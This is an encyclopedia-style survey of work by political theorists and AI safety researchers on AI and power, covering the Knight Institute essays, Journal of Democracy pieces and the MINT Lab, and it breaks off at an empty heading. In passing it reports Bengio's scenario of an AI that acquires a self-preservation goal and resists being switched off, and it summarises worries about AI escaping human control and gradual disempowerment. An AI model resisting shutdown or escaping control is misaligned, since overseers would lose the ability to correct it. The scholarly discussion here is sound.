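# Collaborations between political theorists and AI safety researchers on AI power

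## The two groups and how to tell whether an exchange changed anything

Collaborations between political theorists and artificial intelligence (AI) safety researchers are a small part of AI research. They date from about 2022 and take the form of essay series, university labs, fellowships, workshops and joint papers. Their common subject is power, meaning who will make the important decisions, and by what right, as AI systems take over more of the work of running economies and governments. AI safety researchers study how to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it. The political theorists involved are mostly democratic theorists, that is, philosophers and political scientists who study what democracy is, what justifies it and what sustains it.

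### What each group studies and who pays for it

Much safety research is technical. Researchers test models for dangerous abilities, try to work out what happens inside them, and look for ways to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. Proposals for governing AI are a growing part of the field. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* traces the field's origins to Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and describes how most of the work came to be done outside universities, at AI companies and non-profits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research. Safety researchers want to share results quickly, so they post papers on the preprint server arXiv, often long before peer review, and many publish first on LessWrong, a web forum, or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn,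 told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years anywhere else.

The money comes largely from donors with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good. The best known is Coefficient Giving (until recently Open Philanthropy). According to the outlet Transformer, it had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of transformative AI. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, so the outlet is part of the field it criticizes as too closed.

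Democratic theorists mostly hold university posts in politics, philosophy or law. They write for peer-reviewed journals and university presses, which can take years to publish an argument. Some also write for a wider public, as Danielle Allen, a political theorist at Harvard, did with *The Real Dangers of Generative AI* in the *Journal of Democracy*. Universities pay their salaries, and research councils and private foundations fund their projects. *AI and Democracy* (Shevin, Born and Kirby, 2026) drew on interviews with 40 funders, researchers and advocates, one of whom complained that funders had for too long understood democracy "really narrowly", as a matter of voting rights, voting technology and secure elections. A project on who should control a superhuman machine would not fit easily into a grant programme of that kind.

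The two groups also mean different things by "power". Safety researchers tend to treat it as a capacity to bring about outcomes, whoever or whatever has it. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) summarises the standard worry that as AI systems get better at pursuing long-range goals without supervision, they may come to gather resources, because resources help with almost any goal, and that their goals may conflict with human flourishing. Democratic theorists tend to treat power as a relation in which one party can decide matters for another, and they ask what say the other party has. They may therefore object even to an AI that does exactly what its owner wants, because of who the owner is and how little anyone else can do about it.

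### The basic concepts

Legitimacy makes power rightful, not merely effective. An occupying army may keep good order in a town and still have no right to rule it. The question of rightful power came up among the AI companies in November 2026. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems, while Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly defended human control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

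Democratic theorists disagree about where democratic legitimacy comes from. On deliberative accounts, which the philosopher Jürgen Habermas did much to develop, laws get their authority from reasoned discussion among the people who must live under them. Other accounts base legitimacy on organised competition for power. The economist Joseph Schumpeter gave the classic statement of that view in 1942, describing a system in which parties compete for votes and the winners decide until the voters remove them. This disagreement affects what theorists want from AI. Someone who values discussion may welcome software that helps thousands of people reason together, while a theorist in Schumpeter's tradition will first ask whether an opposition can still organise and win.

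Deliberative theorists' favourite institution is the mini-public, a randomly selected group of citizens who deliberate on a question on behalf of the wider public. Choosing decision-makers by lottery is called sortition, and critics object that voters cannot remove a body chosen this way.

Alignment means making an AI system act on the goals or norms intended for it. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) point out in *Views on AI aren't binary* that the term leaves open whether the system should follow people's stated preferences, their interests or their values, whether it should answer to one person or a group, and how anyone could combine many people's preferences into one. Political theorists worked on that last problem long before computers existed.

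Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Some safety researchers use "AGI safety" and "AI safety" interchangeably, which makes the field mainly about future systems rather than today's.

Gradual disempowerment, a term from a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, is the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government. It doesn't require a sudden takeover, because a government that no longer depends on its citizens' work and taxes has less reason to listen to them.

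Power concentration occurs when a small group, such as a company's leadership or a faction within a government, gains control over decisions that many people used to share. Some people gain from power concentration, at least for a time, whereas gradual disempowerment could leave everyone worse off. In *The Real Dangers of Generative AI*, Allen (2024) warns of both the collapse of democratic control over key state functions and the concentration of political and economic power in a few hands.

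### Safety, ethics and the theorists in between

AI safety and AI ethics researchers were already quarrelling when democratic theorists turned to advanced AI around 2022 and 2023. AI ethics researchers study harms that present systems already cause, such as biased decisions, surveillance and the mistreatment of workers, and they generally blame companies and existing inequality. According to Bristow and colleagues, one source of the disagreement is factual. Safety researchers think people will eventually be able to build autonomous systems that nobody can control, while ethics researchers think the chance of this in the foreseeable future is close to zero. This difference leads to disputes about urgency, money and good faith.

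The quarrel became public in the spring of 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. By early May it had more than 27,000 signatures. Its first footnote cites "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others on the risks of large language models. But DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* countered that the harms of AI are "real and present" and follow from the acts of people and corporations. On 30 May, a one-sentence statement declared the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and more than 350 others signed it.

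In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) tried to measure how separate the two fields are. They identified 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve computer science conferences between 2020 and 2025, of which only 609 used the vocabulary of both. In the co-author network, 83.1% of ties stayed within one camp. Chains of up to five co-authorships link 16.9% of the possible pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% expected by chance. The gap is real but less dramatic than their word "schism" suggests. Of the authors with at least two papers in the sample, 51% had used both vocabularies. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the camps, but the figure is still 52.9% when the safety and ethics labels are randomly reshuffled, so most of that dependence on a few people comes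 from the shape of the network rather than the division between the camps. None of the twelve conferences is a venue for political theory, so the study provides almost no evidence about democratic theorists.

Their conduct in 2023 fitted neither camp well. Allen signed the pause letter, a safety document that also made the democratic demand that decisions about the future of civilisation "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". According to Harvard Kennedy School, the fears she raised in an interview were a flood of misinformation and AI's capacity to impersonate people, which an ethics researcher could have raised just as well. Two months later Seth Lazar, a political philosopher at the Australian National University, and two technologists argued against the extinction statement in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023).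 According to the summary in MINT Lab's *Response to Statement on Existential Risk*, they argued that the danger comes from the people in a position to control AI, and that the best protection against catastrophe is a strong research community working on the better-understood risks of actual systems.

Lazar did not think safety was the wrong goal. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (*Science*, 2023), he and the sociologist Alondra Nelson argued that the prevailing technical agenda could not answer the critical questions and that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the dangers of advanced AI, present or future. This approach studies AI together with the institutions, incentives and power relations around it.

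The poor fit also has a conceptual cause, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini come close to stating. They argue that research counts as AI safety research if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI. They prefer this definition to two narrower ideas they find in the field: that AI safety covers only catastrophes from future systems, and that it is a branch of safety engineering. Their definition includes bias, privacy and the private concentration of power, which safety researchers have often treated as marginal. They say the boundary matters in practice because it affects who works with whom, which research gets priority and whose advice policymakers hear.

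Even this definition leaves out much of what democratic theorists do. Questions about power and legitimacy, they write, "are not naturally posed in the language of harm reduction". Suppose a company's AI ran a city well and hurt no one, but nobody in the city had agreed to the arrangement. A democratic theorist would have a great deal to say about this, even though a researcher looking for harm would have little to report. Safety research, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe it, generally takes for granted that an outcome is harmful and that someone can measure it. A theorist of legitimacy wants to argue about both points, so calling rule without consent a harm would not be enough to bring the theorist's work into the field. Democratic theory is therefore part of AI safety when it deals with the damage that concentrated power does, but not when it asks who may rule.

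The divide was still there in 2025, when Shevin and Born did their research. One interviewee described "a bit of a missing middle" between people who expect AI to be a huge deal, who work on existential risk, and people who work on ethics and fairness, who mostly think AI isn't very good. Fewer than one in ten interviewees prioritized runaway superintelligence, although Shevin and colleagues concede that their sample leaned towards funders of nearer-term work. They name gradual disempowerment as a possible bridge between the two groups, because people can worry about it without believing machines will revolt.

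### Four tests of a changed agenda

A direct exchange is a case in which members of both groups write together, or one answers the other by name. Such exchanges are fairly easy to find. Agenda change is harder to establish. It is a later difference in what a group studies, funds or builds that someone can trace to an exchange. A pleasant workshop does not amount to one, and neither does a citation in a list of related work. Four kinds of evidence do count:

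1. A researcher revises a position and credits the exchange for it.
2. A concept from one group does work in a later argument by the other. The check is to take the concept out and see whether the argument still stands.
3. A university, company or funder creates a post, grant or programme that crosses the two fields.
4. An AI company or a public body changes what it does, for instance how it decides on the rules that a model must follow.

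The clearest evidence that an exchange changed something is a scholar crediting an opponent for a revised view, but scholars seldom do this. New funding shows that a funder changed its priorities, though the recipients may carry on with the work they were already doing. A change in practice matters most to everyone outside the two fields, but it is usually the hardest to trace because companies rarely explain where an idea came from.

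The main difficulty with all four is that AI has improved very fast since 2022, which could have produced the same changes without any exchange. Applications to MATS, a training programme for new safety researchers, rose roughly twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer, and conversations with political theorists do not explain that rise. Shevin and colleagues had a small version of this problem within a single project. They finished their interviews in the autumn of 2025, and by publication in March 2026 they had to add a note that AI systems had since improved rapidly, which in their view reinforced many of the interviewees' concerns.

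The timing of Allen's writing doesn't settle whether safety researchers influenced it. The pause letter that she signed in March 2023 asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization", and by January 2024 she was warning of the collapse of democratic control over key state functions. The safety researchers' worry about lost control may have changed what she wrote about. But she could also have reached this warning without them, because GPT-4 came into ordinary use over those ten months and democratic theorists feared power in few hands long before any AI company existed.

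An acknowledgement by Allen would help to decide between them, and so would a concept that she could only have taken from the safety literature. Where neither exists, two weaker checks remain. The first is to compare people who took part in an exchange with similar colleagues who did not, although people who accept such invitations are often already curious about the other field. The second is to look at what changed. Faster progress in AI would make almost anyone who followed it more worried or more hurried, but it would not by itself lead an engineer to distinguish deliberative from competitive democracy, or a democratic theorist to ask how a company tests a model before release.

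## Essay series and journals that published both groups

The simplest way to bring the two groups together is to publish them in the same place. Shared publication is weak evidence that they exchanged ideas, because an editor can print a safety researcher beside a democratic theorist when neither has read the other. The main examples are an essay series from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, two issues of the *Journal of Democracy*, and an essay from a Harvard workshop on reimagining democracy.

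### How the Knight series worked

The Knight First Amendment Institute, which litigates free speech cases and commissions research, appointed Seth Lazar as senior AI adviser in August 2024 for the coming academic year. According to its announcement, *Seth Lazar Joins Knight Institute as Senior AI Advisor* (2024), his project would build up sociotechnical AI safety, the approach he and Nelson had called for in *Science* a year earlier. The institute expected authors to come from universities, the technology industry and the national AI safety institutes.

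The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Call for Abstracts* gave authors until 20 September 2024 to send an abstract of 500 to 1,000 words. Lazar and Katy Glenn Bass, the institute's research director, planned to pick 12 to 16 proposals by the end of that month, which left the chosen authors less than four weeks to write a draft. They were to read one another's papers before meeting privately in New York on 18 and 19 November. The meeting was to be followed by revision, peer review if time allowed, a public symposium in April 2025 and publication on the institute's website. Authors would share $6,000 for each paper of 6,000 to 8,000 words, so 16 papers would have cost $96,000 in fees, plus travel and hotels.

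The institute's questions left the groups plenty to argue about: what a society with advanced AI should aim for, what threatens democratic freedoms, what anyone can do about the threats, and how to study them. It welcomed criticism of AI safety as a field, and even proposals to displace the sociotechnical approach it was trying to promote. But it did not ask any author to answer another in print. Participants criticized drafts at a closed meeting, so outsiders cannot tell who raised which objections or what they changed.

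The organisers of the Knight series could have required the two groups to reply to each other, for example by commissioning papers in pairs, one from each group, or by giving every draft a critic from the other group and publishing the critic's comments. The magazine *Boston Review* does something similar in its forums, where several people respond to a lead essay and its author then answers them. This takes more time, and some authors would decline to take part, but it would leave a public record of who objected to what, which the Knight series lacks.

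### Panels and authors

The symposium took place at Columbia on 10 and 11 April 2025, with the university's engineering school as co-sponsor. In a post to a civic technology mailing list, Sobieski (2025) listed its seven panels and two keynote speakers, Ben Buchanan of Johns Hopkins University and Erica Chenoweth of Harvard. Four panels covered how to regulate AI during political upheaval, how AI agents will affect politics and the economy, whether AI can help citizens reach agreement, and whether general-purpose systems could repair online public debate.

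The other three panels came closer to safety research. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's programme, *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Freedoms* (2025), the organisers of a panel on safe AI complained that narrowly technical approaches mischaracterise the risks and miss opportunities to reduce them. A panel on transformative AI discussed how society could prepare for much more powerful systems within the decade. Companies use alignment techniques partly to avoid lawsuits and embarrassment, and the panel on free expression considered how this affects the freedom of the people who use their models, a question that few safety researchers would have raised.

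The Knight First Amendment Institute's project page lists twelve essays. Nine of them also appear on the Institute's page headed *Artificial Intelligence*, and another is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. These ten essays show little mixing of the two groups in their authorship.

Democratic theorists wrote four of the ten without a safety researcher. The political scientist Henry Farrell co-wrote two of these. He wrote *AI as Social Technology* with the statistician Cosma Shalizi. *AI and Democratic Publics* (Farrell and Han, 2025) criticises the unstated assumptions about democracy in work such as Aviv Ovadya's. Lazar co-wrote the other two. *The AI Power Disparity Index*, which he wrote with four colleagues, including the computer scientist Hoda Heidari, proposes a way to measure how power is shifting among those who build and use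 AI. He wrote *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar who was then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

One essay, *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, proposes tests for harms that develop only over repeated use. Its five authors include safety researchers, among them Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI and Lama Ahmad of OpenAI, but no democratic theorist.

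One essay, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, has authors from both groups. Its eleven authors include Iason Gabriel, a political philosopher at Google DeepMind, and Anca Dragan, who led safety and alignment research there. The two were already colleagues, so the Knight Institute published their collaboration but did not start it.

The remaining four have neither. Besides *AI as Normal Technology*, they are an essay on the governance of AI risk by Deirdre Mulligan and two co-authors, a scale of autonomy for AI agents by Kevin Feng and two co-authors, and an essay by the economist Daniel Susskind on what work will remain for people.

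The count depends on the definition of safety research. Under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition, the essays on risk governance and agent autonomy would both qualify as safety research, and Heidari's work on the harms of algorithms might make the power index a second mixed paper. Even then, eight of the ten essays would have come from only one group or from neither.

### Lazar and Cuéllar on AI agents

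In *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, Lazar and Cuéllar (2025) discuss software agents that can do a wide range of computer tasks as well as a competent or expert person. These agents can finish tasks by themselves, but people still decide which tasks they take on. Lazar and Cuéllar exclude AI that does scientific research at a superhuman level, where many safety researchers see the greatest danger. They try to identify features of agents that would make particular harms or benefits more likely, given the current condition of democracies, but decline to forecast the overall effect of agents on society.

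That condition is poor. By their figures, 2.3 billion of the world's 8.2 billion people lived in democracies in 2024, down from 3.9 billion of 7.5 billion in 2016. They expect AI agents to worsen four existing problems: economic inequality, distrust in public debate, the power of large companies, and elected leaders who use the law to remove checks on themselves.

A rough calculation supports the point about companies. Wages and salaries in the United States come to more than $12.5 trillion a year, while Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Meta together had about $2.06 trillion in revenue in 2024. The five companies could double their revenue by capturing about a sixth of those wages and salaries. Lazar and Cuéllar think that popular self-rule cannot work alongside private interests of that size. But the AI companies might not capture that much, because competition could pass much of the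 money on to customers. Later in the essay, Lazar and Cuéllar themselves describe the market for frontier models as fairly open and expect capable agents to be cheap.

Some of the threats they describe are new. Advertising and propaganda are one-way messages that change few minds, whereas people are much more likely to believe a friend whose approval they want. Winning someone's trust to manipulate them has always taken a lot of work. An AI companion could do that work at almost no cost, and someone who bought the company behind it could later turn it against its users.

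Lazar and Cuéllar also worry about perfect obedience. A president's orders now pass through officials and soldiers who can delay, question or refuse them. If AI agents ran much of the civil service or the army and simply followed orders, that check on the president would disappear. Designers could give agents grounds for refusing an order, but Lazar and Cuéllar warn that this has its own risks. The problem applies to any definition of alignment as doing what the operator wants, because an agent that met this definition could still help to end a democracy.

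Lazar and Cuéllar also suggest agents that work for citizens by helping them act on their considered goals, protecting them from surveillance and manipulation, or arguing their case against companies and governments. But they set limits on this delegation. They argue that citizens come to see one another's interests through direct dealings, and that an agent that stood in for them would remove the reason for taking part. Collective decisions also need procedures simple enough for the losers to check, which rules out a neural network that ordinary citizens cannot understand.

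The essay comes close to meeting the first test, which is whether an author credits an exchange for a revised view. In six footnotes, Lazar and Cuéllar thank someone for a particular point or phrase. Three of these name Aziz Huq, a constitutional lawyer who pressed them, for example, on whether cyberattacks threaten democracy in particular or just effective government of any kind. None of the six concerns loss of control. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, appears only in the general list of thanks.

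Two ideas from safety research, loss of control and resilience, do appear in the argument. Lazar and Cuéllar mention that states might lose control of agents they had built as weapons, but only as one of three kinds of emergency that a strongman could exploit, and their case about executive power would stand without it. Resilience matters more, since the whole essay leads up to a call for institutions that can absorb shocks. They introduce the idea with a citation to *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a 2024 paper by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, including Anderljung. But political scientists have long studied how democracies survive pressure, and Bernardi's paper came out before the Knight workshop. Lazar and Cuéllar had evidently read safety research, but they need not have learned of it through the series.

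The evidence is clearer on the third test, new posts and programmes. A free-speech institute created a post for Lazar, a political philosopher, and paid for a year's work on advanced AI. He had set out that agenda before he arrived, so what the institute supported changed more than his views did. The Australian Research Council and the Templeton World Charity Foundation supported his research on the essay, and the McGovern Foundation supported Cuéllar's.

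### Three essays in the *Journal of Democracy*

The *Journal of Democracy* published safety researchers earlier than the Knight Institute did. *Will AI End Democracy?* introduced a symposium of six essays in the journal's October 2023 issue. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, and Tom Davidson, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, each wrote an essay about losing control of AI. The other four covered misinformation, jobs, the data that autocracies collect, and, in Ovadya's essay, new democratic institutions. Danielle Allen's essay with the economist E. Glen Weyl followed in January 2024.

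Bengio (2023), in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, compares misalignment to a problem with contracts. A client can never specify everything it wants, so a capable contractor may follow the instructions exactly and still defeat their purpose. A powerful AI with a slightly wrong goal could do the same, and if it also acquired the goal of preserving itself, it would resist attempts to switch it off. Regulation would reduce this risk but not remove it, because some countries will have weak rules and some developers will ignore them. Bengio therefore wants a "Plan B", a network of non-profit laboratories in several democracies that would build AI to defend people against rogue systems. Governments would provide most of the money but not run the laboratories. The laboratories would share their results with one another and keep much of the work secret from outsiders.

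Democracy is part of Bengio's safety plan. He argues that dictators are likely to make dangerous decisions about AI because nobody checks their judgement and they care mainly about staying in power. He compares a dictator to a machine-learning system trained by maximum likelihood, which settles on the single explanation that best fits the data. Democratic decision-making is closer to Bayesian reasoning, which keeps all the plausible explanations and weighs them. Spreading the laboratories over several democracies would also protect everyone else if one of those democracies failed.

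A democratic theorist could have challenged both halves of this plan. Voters would struggle to supervise secret laboratories, even ones with good charters. The comparison with Bayesian reasoning treats democracy as a way of finding good answers, which doesn't explain why people who lose a vote should accept the result. Two years later Lazar and Cuéllar called a similar view a fundamental error, but they were criticising plans to automate democratic procedures, not Bengio, who also values democracy for its own sake.

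In *The Danger of Runaway AI*, Davidson (2023) reports that experts fear extreme harm within five to twenty years. He worries that developers might build systems that surpass people at persuasion, strategy, hacking and research, design them to pursue goals on their own, and accidentally give them the wrong goals. He thinks this danger comes from the technology itself rather than any particular use of it, so rules for individual products would not be enough. It could also appear suddenly if AI sped up AI research. He wants governments to set safety standards in advance and require the few companies that develop the most advanced systems to hold a licence.

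Allen and Weyl describe two dangers, collapse and singularity, which Allen explained to Gultasli in *Prof. Allen*, an interview for the European Center for Populism Studies. In a collapse, false content and unreliable identities destroy the information that citizens and institutions need to govern. In a singularity, power gathers in few hands, through money or through control of data and surveillance. Futurists had long used "singularity" for the moment when machine intelligence escapes human control, but Allen and Weyl applied it to human power. Their argument would be the same if they had written "concentration" throughout, so the word alone doesn't pass the second test.

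All three essays describe AI developers as having too little oversight, but they imply different remedies. Davidson would license the few companies at the frontier. Bengio warns that licences, and limits on releasing powerful models openly, could give the people who control those companies excessive power. These two safety researchers, writing in the same issue of a journal about democracy, thus disagree on a question that democratic theorists study. Allen prefers antitrust action, and told Gultasli that the United States needs a new era of trust-busting, like the one that broke up industrial monopolies in the early twentieth century. She also regards private power as an existing problem, whereas Davidson was writing in 2023 mostly about systems that did not yet exist.

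None of the three essays presents itself as a reply to another. Bengio doesn't name Davidson in his passage on licensing. Only Allen and Weyl, who published later, had time to reply, but they introduced their essay as an analysis of generative AI and didn't mention Bengio or Davidson in the abstract. When Allen explained the two dangers to Gultasli, she didn't describe them as an answer to anyone either. The Journal of Democracy's editors later included all three essays in *Safeguarding Democracy for the AI Era*, a free selection of ten, which made them easier to compare but added no responses. The selection also includes Jackson and Woolley's *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy* (2025), which returns to the concentration of wealth and power and warns that only a façade of democracy might survive it.

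Davidson's emphasis had changed by 2026, when he was at the research organisation Forethought. In *Tom Davidson*, he warned Gultasli that companies or governments could use superintelligent AI against democracy. He pointed out that soldiers and officials can refuse illegal orders, while developers could program AI workers for complete obedience. He also feared that a few hundred or a few thousand people might control the most powerful systems if governments or companies restricted access to them. Bengio had raised a similar concern about restrictions in 2023, and Lazar and Cuéllar had made the point about obedience in 2025. This looks like the kind of change that the first test is meant to detect, but Davidson credited none of the three. His own research on how fast AI might improve could have led him to the same concerns, because anyone who expects a company to gain a sudden lead has reason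 to ask how it would use that lead.

### Lazar and Pascal on whether to permit AGI

The security expert Bruce Schneier convenes the Interdisciplinary Workshop on Reimagining Democracy at Harvard, where academics and practitioners consider how people might design democracy today. Harvard's Ash Center published a series of essays from the workshop. Lazar wrote one of them, *AGI and Democracy* (Lazar and Pascal, 2023), with Alex Pascal, who had worked on policy for AI and democracy in the Biden White House. The essay's cover date of March 2023 must be a mistake for March 2024, because the text looks back on the whole of 2023 and an earlier version, *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* (Lazar and Pascal, 2024), came out on 13 February 2024.

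Lazar and Pascal wanted to settle whether democracies should allow the pursuit of AGI at all, a question that came before the guardrails that policy debate had mostly concerned. They argue that AGI could reshape economies, politics and culture more than any previous invention. In a democracy the people govern as equals, so a choice this large belongs to them, yet a few people at a few companies are making it. They add that AGI is not inevitable, since societies have held back human cloning. That comparison is rather weak, because few companies stood to profit from cloning people and most of the public disliked the idea, whereas AGI has enormous investment and many willing customers.

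Even if voters did approve, Lazar and Pascal would want more than consultation. They welcome the fact that AI companies had begun to ask the public how their models should behave. But a company that asks for input still decides which questions are open, and they expect investors to prevail whenever profit and the public interest conflict. They cite OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, when the non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman and he returned within days. They propose a publicly funded developer alongside the private ones, on at least ten times the scale of existing American plans for public AI research.

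The last part of the argument assumes that the safety researchers succeed, and AGI is aligned and poses no threat to human survival. It would then be better than most people at governing, and clubs, schools and government agencies would have good reasons to let it write and enforce their rules. Over time it would also choose which problems to work on, and eventually set a society's priorities. Nobody would have seized power, and people could still formally intervene, but decades of research on automation suggest that they rarely supervise well once a machine does the work. Lazar and Pascal conclude that technical controls are not enough unless democratic institutions run by people can use them and are expected to do so.

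This is the closest any of these essays comes to a reply. Lazar and Pascal respond to the AI companies' alignment programme and link to OpenAI's research on supervising systems more capable than people, though they do not name any individual safety researcher. The essay also partly passes the second test. Its final argument, that solving the technical problem could leave the political one unsolved, depends on earlier writing about alignment, though its demand for public permission does not. Lazar and Pascal seem to have taken the idea from the companies' public statements, not from a conversation at the workshop. The mechanism they describe is close to what Kulveit and colleagues called gradual disempowerment a year later.

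Lazar's essay had some influence on his next project, a programme that paid people to work on how to bring AI under meaningful democratic control. The Knight First Amendment Institute cited the essay together with Bengio's when it invited papers on the subject, and the two pieces helped to frame the programme. Lazar was one of the people running it, however, so he was probably already convinced that the subject mattered.

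Davidson's later remarks suggest that a safety researcher might answer Lazar and Pascal by saying that a democracy's refusal to build AGI could not stop an autocracy from building it. He told Gultasli that the world would be very dangerous if China developed superintelligent systems while the West lagged behind. But he also thought a pause might soon become necessary, and he wanted governments to prepare an agreement with China before a crisis came. His plan would let companies keep developing AI in the meantime without consulting voters. Lazar and Pascal, for their part, do not explain how one country's voters could make a decision that binds other countries.

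## University labs led by political philosophers

A university lab can last for years, whereas the contributors to an essay series return to their own departments once the last essay appears. A lab's director can hire people from several fields, have a philosopher and a programmer run experiments on AI models together, and revise the research programme as the technology changes. Seth Lazar founded the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory (MINT) Lab at the Australian National University (ANU) and has since moved it to Johns Hopkins University. Danielle Allen directs the Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation at Harvard, which hosts the GETTING-Plurality research network. Lazar also belongs to that network, as MINT Lab announced in *Joining Danielle Allen's Interdisciplinary GETTING-Plurality Group*.

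### The MINT Lab's staff and experiments

Lazar came to AI from the ethics of war. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists a doctorate in political theory from Oxford, more than a decade of papers on killing, risk and uncertainty, and leadership of an ANU project on machine intelligence from 2018 to 2021. He launched MINT in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out. The lab's news log puts the move to Johns Hopkins in January 2025, but his CV gives 2026 as the start of the new post. The CV is probably right, since the log also puts another appointment in January 2024, though the Knight Institute announced it that August.

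MINT Lab's website lists 23 members, 16 of whom include philosophy among their fields. The other seven come from subjects such as linguistics, law, cybernetics and computer science. Only three members list political science. All six who list computer science are visiting fellows or students, so the regular staff are mostly philosophers, although they include a research engineer.

The lab's experiments mostly concern normative competence, the ability to recognise the reasons that bear on an action and to act on them. Simple tests of a language model's ethics check only whether its verdict on a moral problem matches the expected one, so a model can pass by recalling a familiar case or by reasoning badly and getting lucky. *Discerning What Matters* reviews the existing tests and proposes one that covers several dimensions of moral judgement. Daniel Kilov, a philosopher and cognitive scientist,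 wrote it with a linguist, a research engineer, a computer scientist and Lazar. A companion paper, *Beyond Verdicts*, sets out how to assess the quality of a model's reasoning as well as its answer. Designing better tests required people who could explain what good moral reasoning is and others who could run the models.

### From algorithmic power to sociotechnical safety

Lazar wrote about power before he wrote about safety. In a handbook chapter of February 2022, he argued that companies and weakened states were exercising a new kind of authority through automated systems. He developed the idea in his Tanner Lectures on AI and Human Values at Stanford in January 2023. Drawing on the philosopher John Dewey, he argued that computing had changed political association as deeply as industrialisation had.

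Seth Lazar of Johns Hopkins University argues that power exercised through algorithms can be acceptable if it serves justified ends, follows legitimate procedures and belongs to someone with the authority to use it. A video platform's ranking system might meet the first condition by ranking abusive content lower, but it would fail the other two if managers changed its rules in secret and nobody had authorised them to govern what a billion people see. An alignment technique that made the system do exactly what the managers wanted would not fix either failure.

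Oxford University Press has scheduled the book of the lectures for 2026 as *The Algorithmic City*, though Tech Policy Press' *Seth Lazar* had announced it as *Connected by Code*. Unlike the Knight series, the book includes replies to Lazar, from the sociologist Marion Fourcade, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and the philosophers Renée Jorgensen and Josh Cohen. None of the four is a safety researcher, and Narayanan had joined Lazar in criticising the extinction statement.

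Later in 2023, Lazar explicitly addressed AI safety in *AI safety on whose terms?*, written with Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. According to Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024), they argued that investment in technical safety didn't settle how AI companies would answer for what they build or who would govern a technology that might transform society. Engineers could, for example, train a model to refuse every harmful request and still leave its maker free to decide what counts as harmful. Lazar and Nelson proposed the sociotechnical approach as a remedy.

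MINT developed the article into a programme of work. It co-hosted a workshop on sociotechnical safety at Stanford that November and won a grant from a safety funder. Early in 2024 Lazar lectured on catastrophic AI risk at Purdue University and at a European workshop on algorithmic fairness, whose audience probably came mostly from the AI ethics side of the dispute. According to MINT Lab, he was also invited to a meeting of the international network of government AI safety institutes in San Francisco.

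Some of the lab's later work is safety research by almost any definition. In 2025 Lazar and a doctoral student, Tim Dubber, argued that autonomous cyber agents built for armies could cause a catastrophe by attacking critical infrastructure. Another doctoral student, Iman Ferestade, won a place at MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, under Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind.

### The 2026 programme

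By 2026 the lab's subject was AGI. Lazar's *Navigating the AGI Reckoning* says that anyone shown today's coding agents in 2022 would have called them AGI, and it does not rule out autonomous superintelligence. Lazar warns that "AGI might kill us all" and tells readers not to play this down just because it sounds like science fiction. Three years earlier he had publicly argued against treating extinction as an urgent priority. He has not entirely reversed himself, because he thinks governments could prevent the worst if they had the political will, and he finds that side of the problem "not so interesting for a philosopher". He has asked the lab to work on what to do if AGI doesn't kill everyone.

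The programme's three parts are alignment, governance and adaptation. Lazar considers an AI system aligned when it responds appropriately to the reasons that apply to it. This requires more than doing what an operator intended, because an instruction is only one reason and others may outweigh it. He believes that language models already analyse moral problems at least as well as human experts. However, their judgements are not yet consistent across cases, and agents break norms they understand. Agents that behave well individually may also behave badly as a group.

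A democratic theorist might worry that this gives a machine too much discretion. An agent that acts on the best reasons could refuse a strongman's order, but it could also refuse an elected government's order because it judged the policy unjust. Kilov and another MINT philosopher, Nick Schuster, argued in 2025 that persistent moral disagreement is a problem for the whole project of aligning AI with values. Lazar and ten co-authors have proposed basing alignment on agreements that people with different stakes would endorse. But a researcher or a model has to work out what people would endorse, without anyone voting on it.

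Adaptation concerns institutions that aren't specific to AI, such as schools and courts. Lazar expects slow institutions to block many of AI's benefits without slowing its most serious risks. He also suggests that many democratic concerns about AI would disappear if it greatly improved public services. This is surprising because he had warned, with Alex Pascal, that a society could hand over its decisions one by one to an AI that governed well. Better services would address the complaint that democracies perform poorly, but they wouldn't give anyone a say in how those services are run.

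### Agents that work for their users

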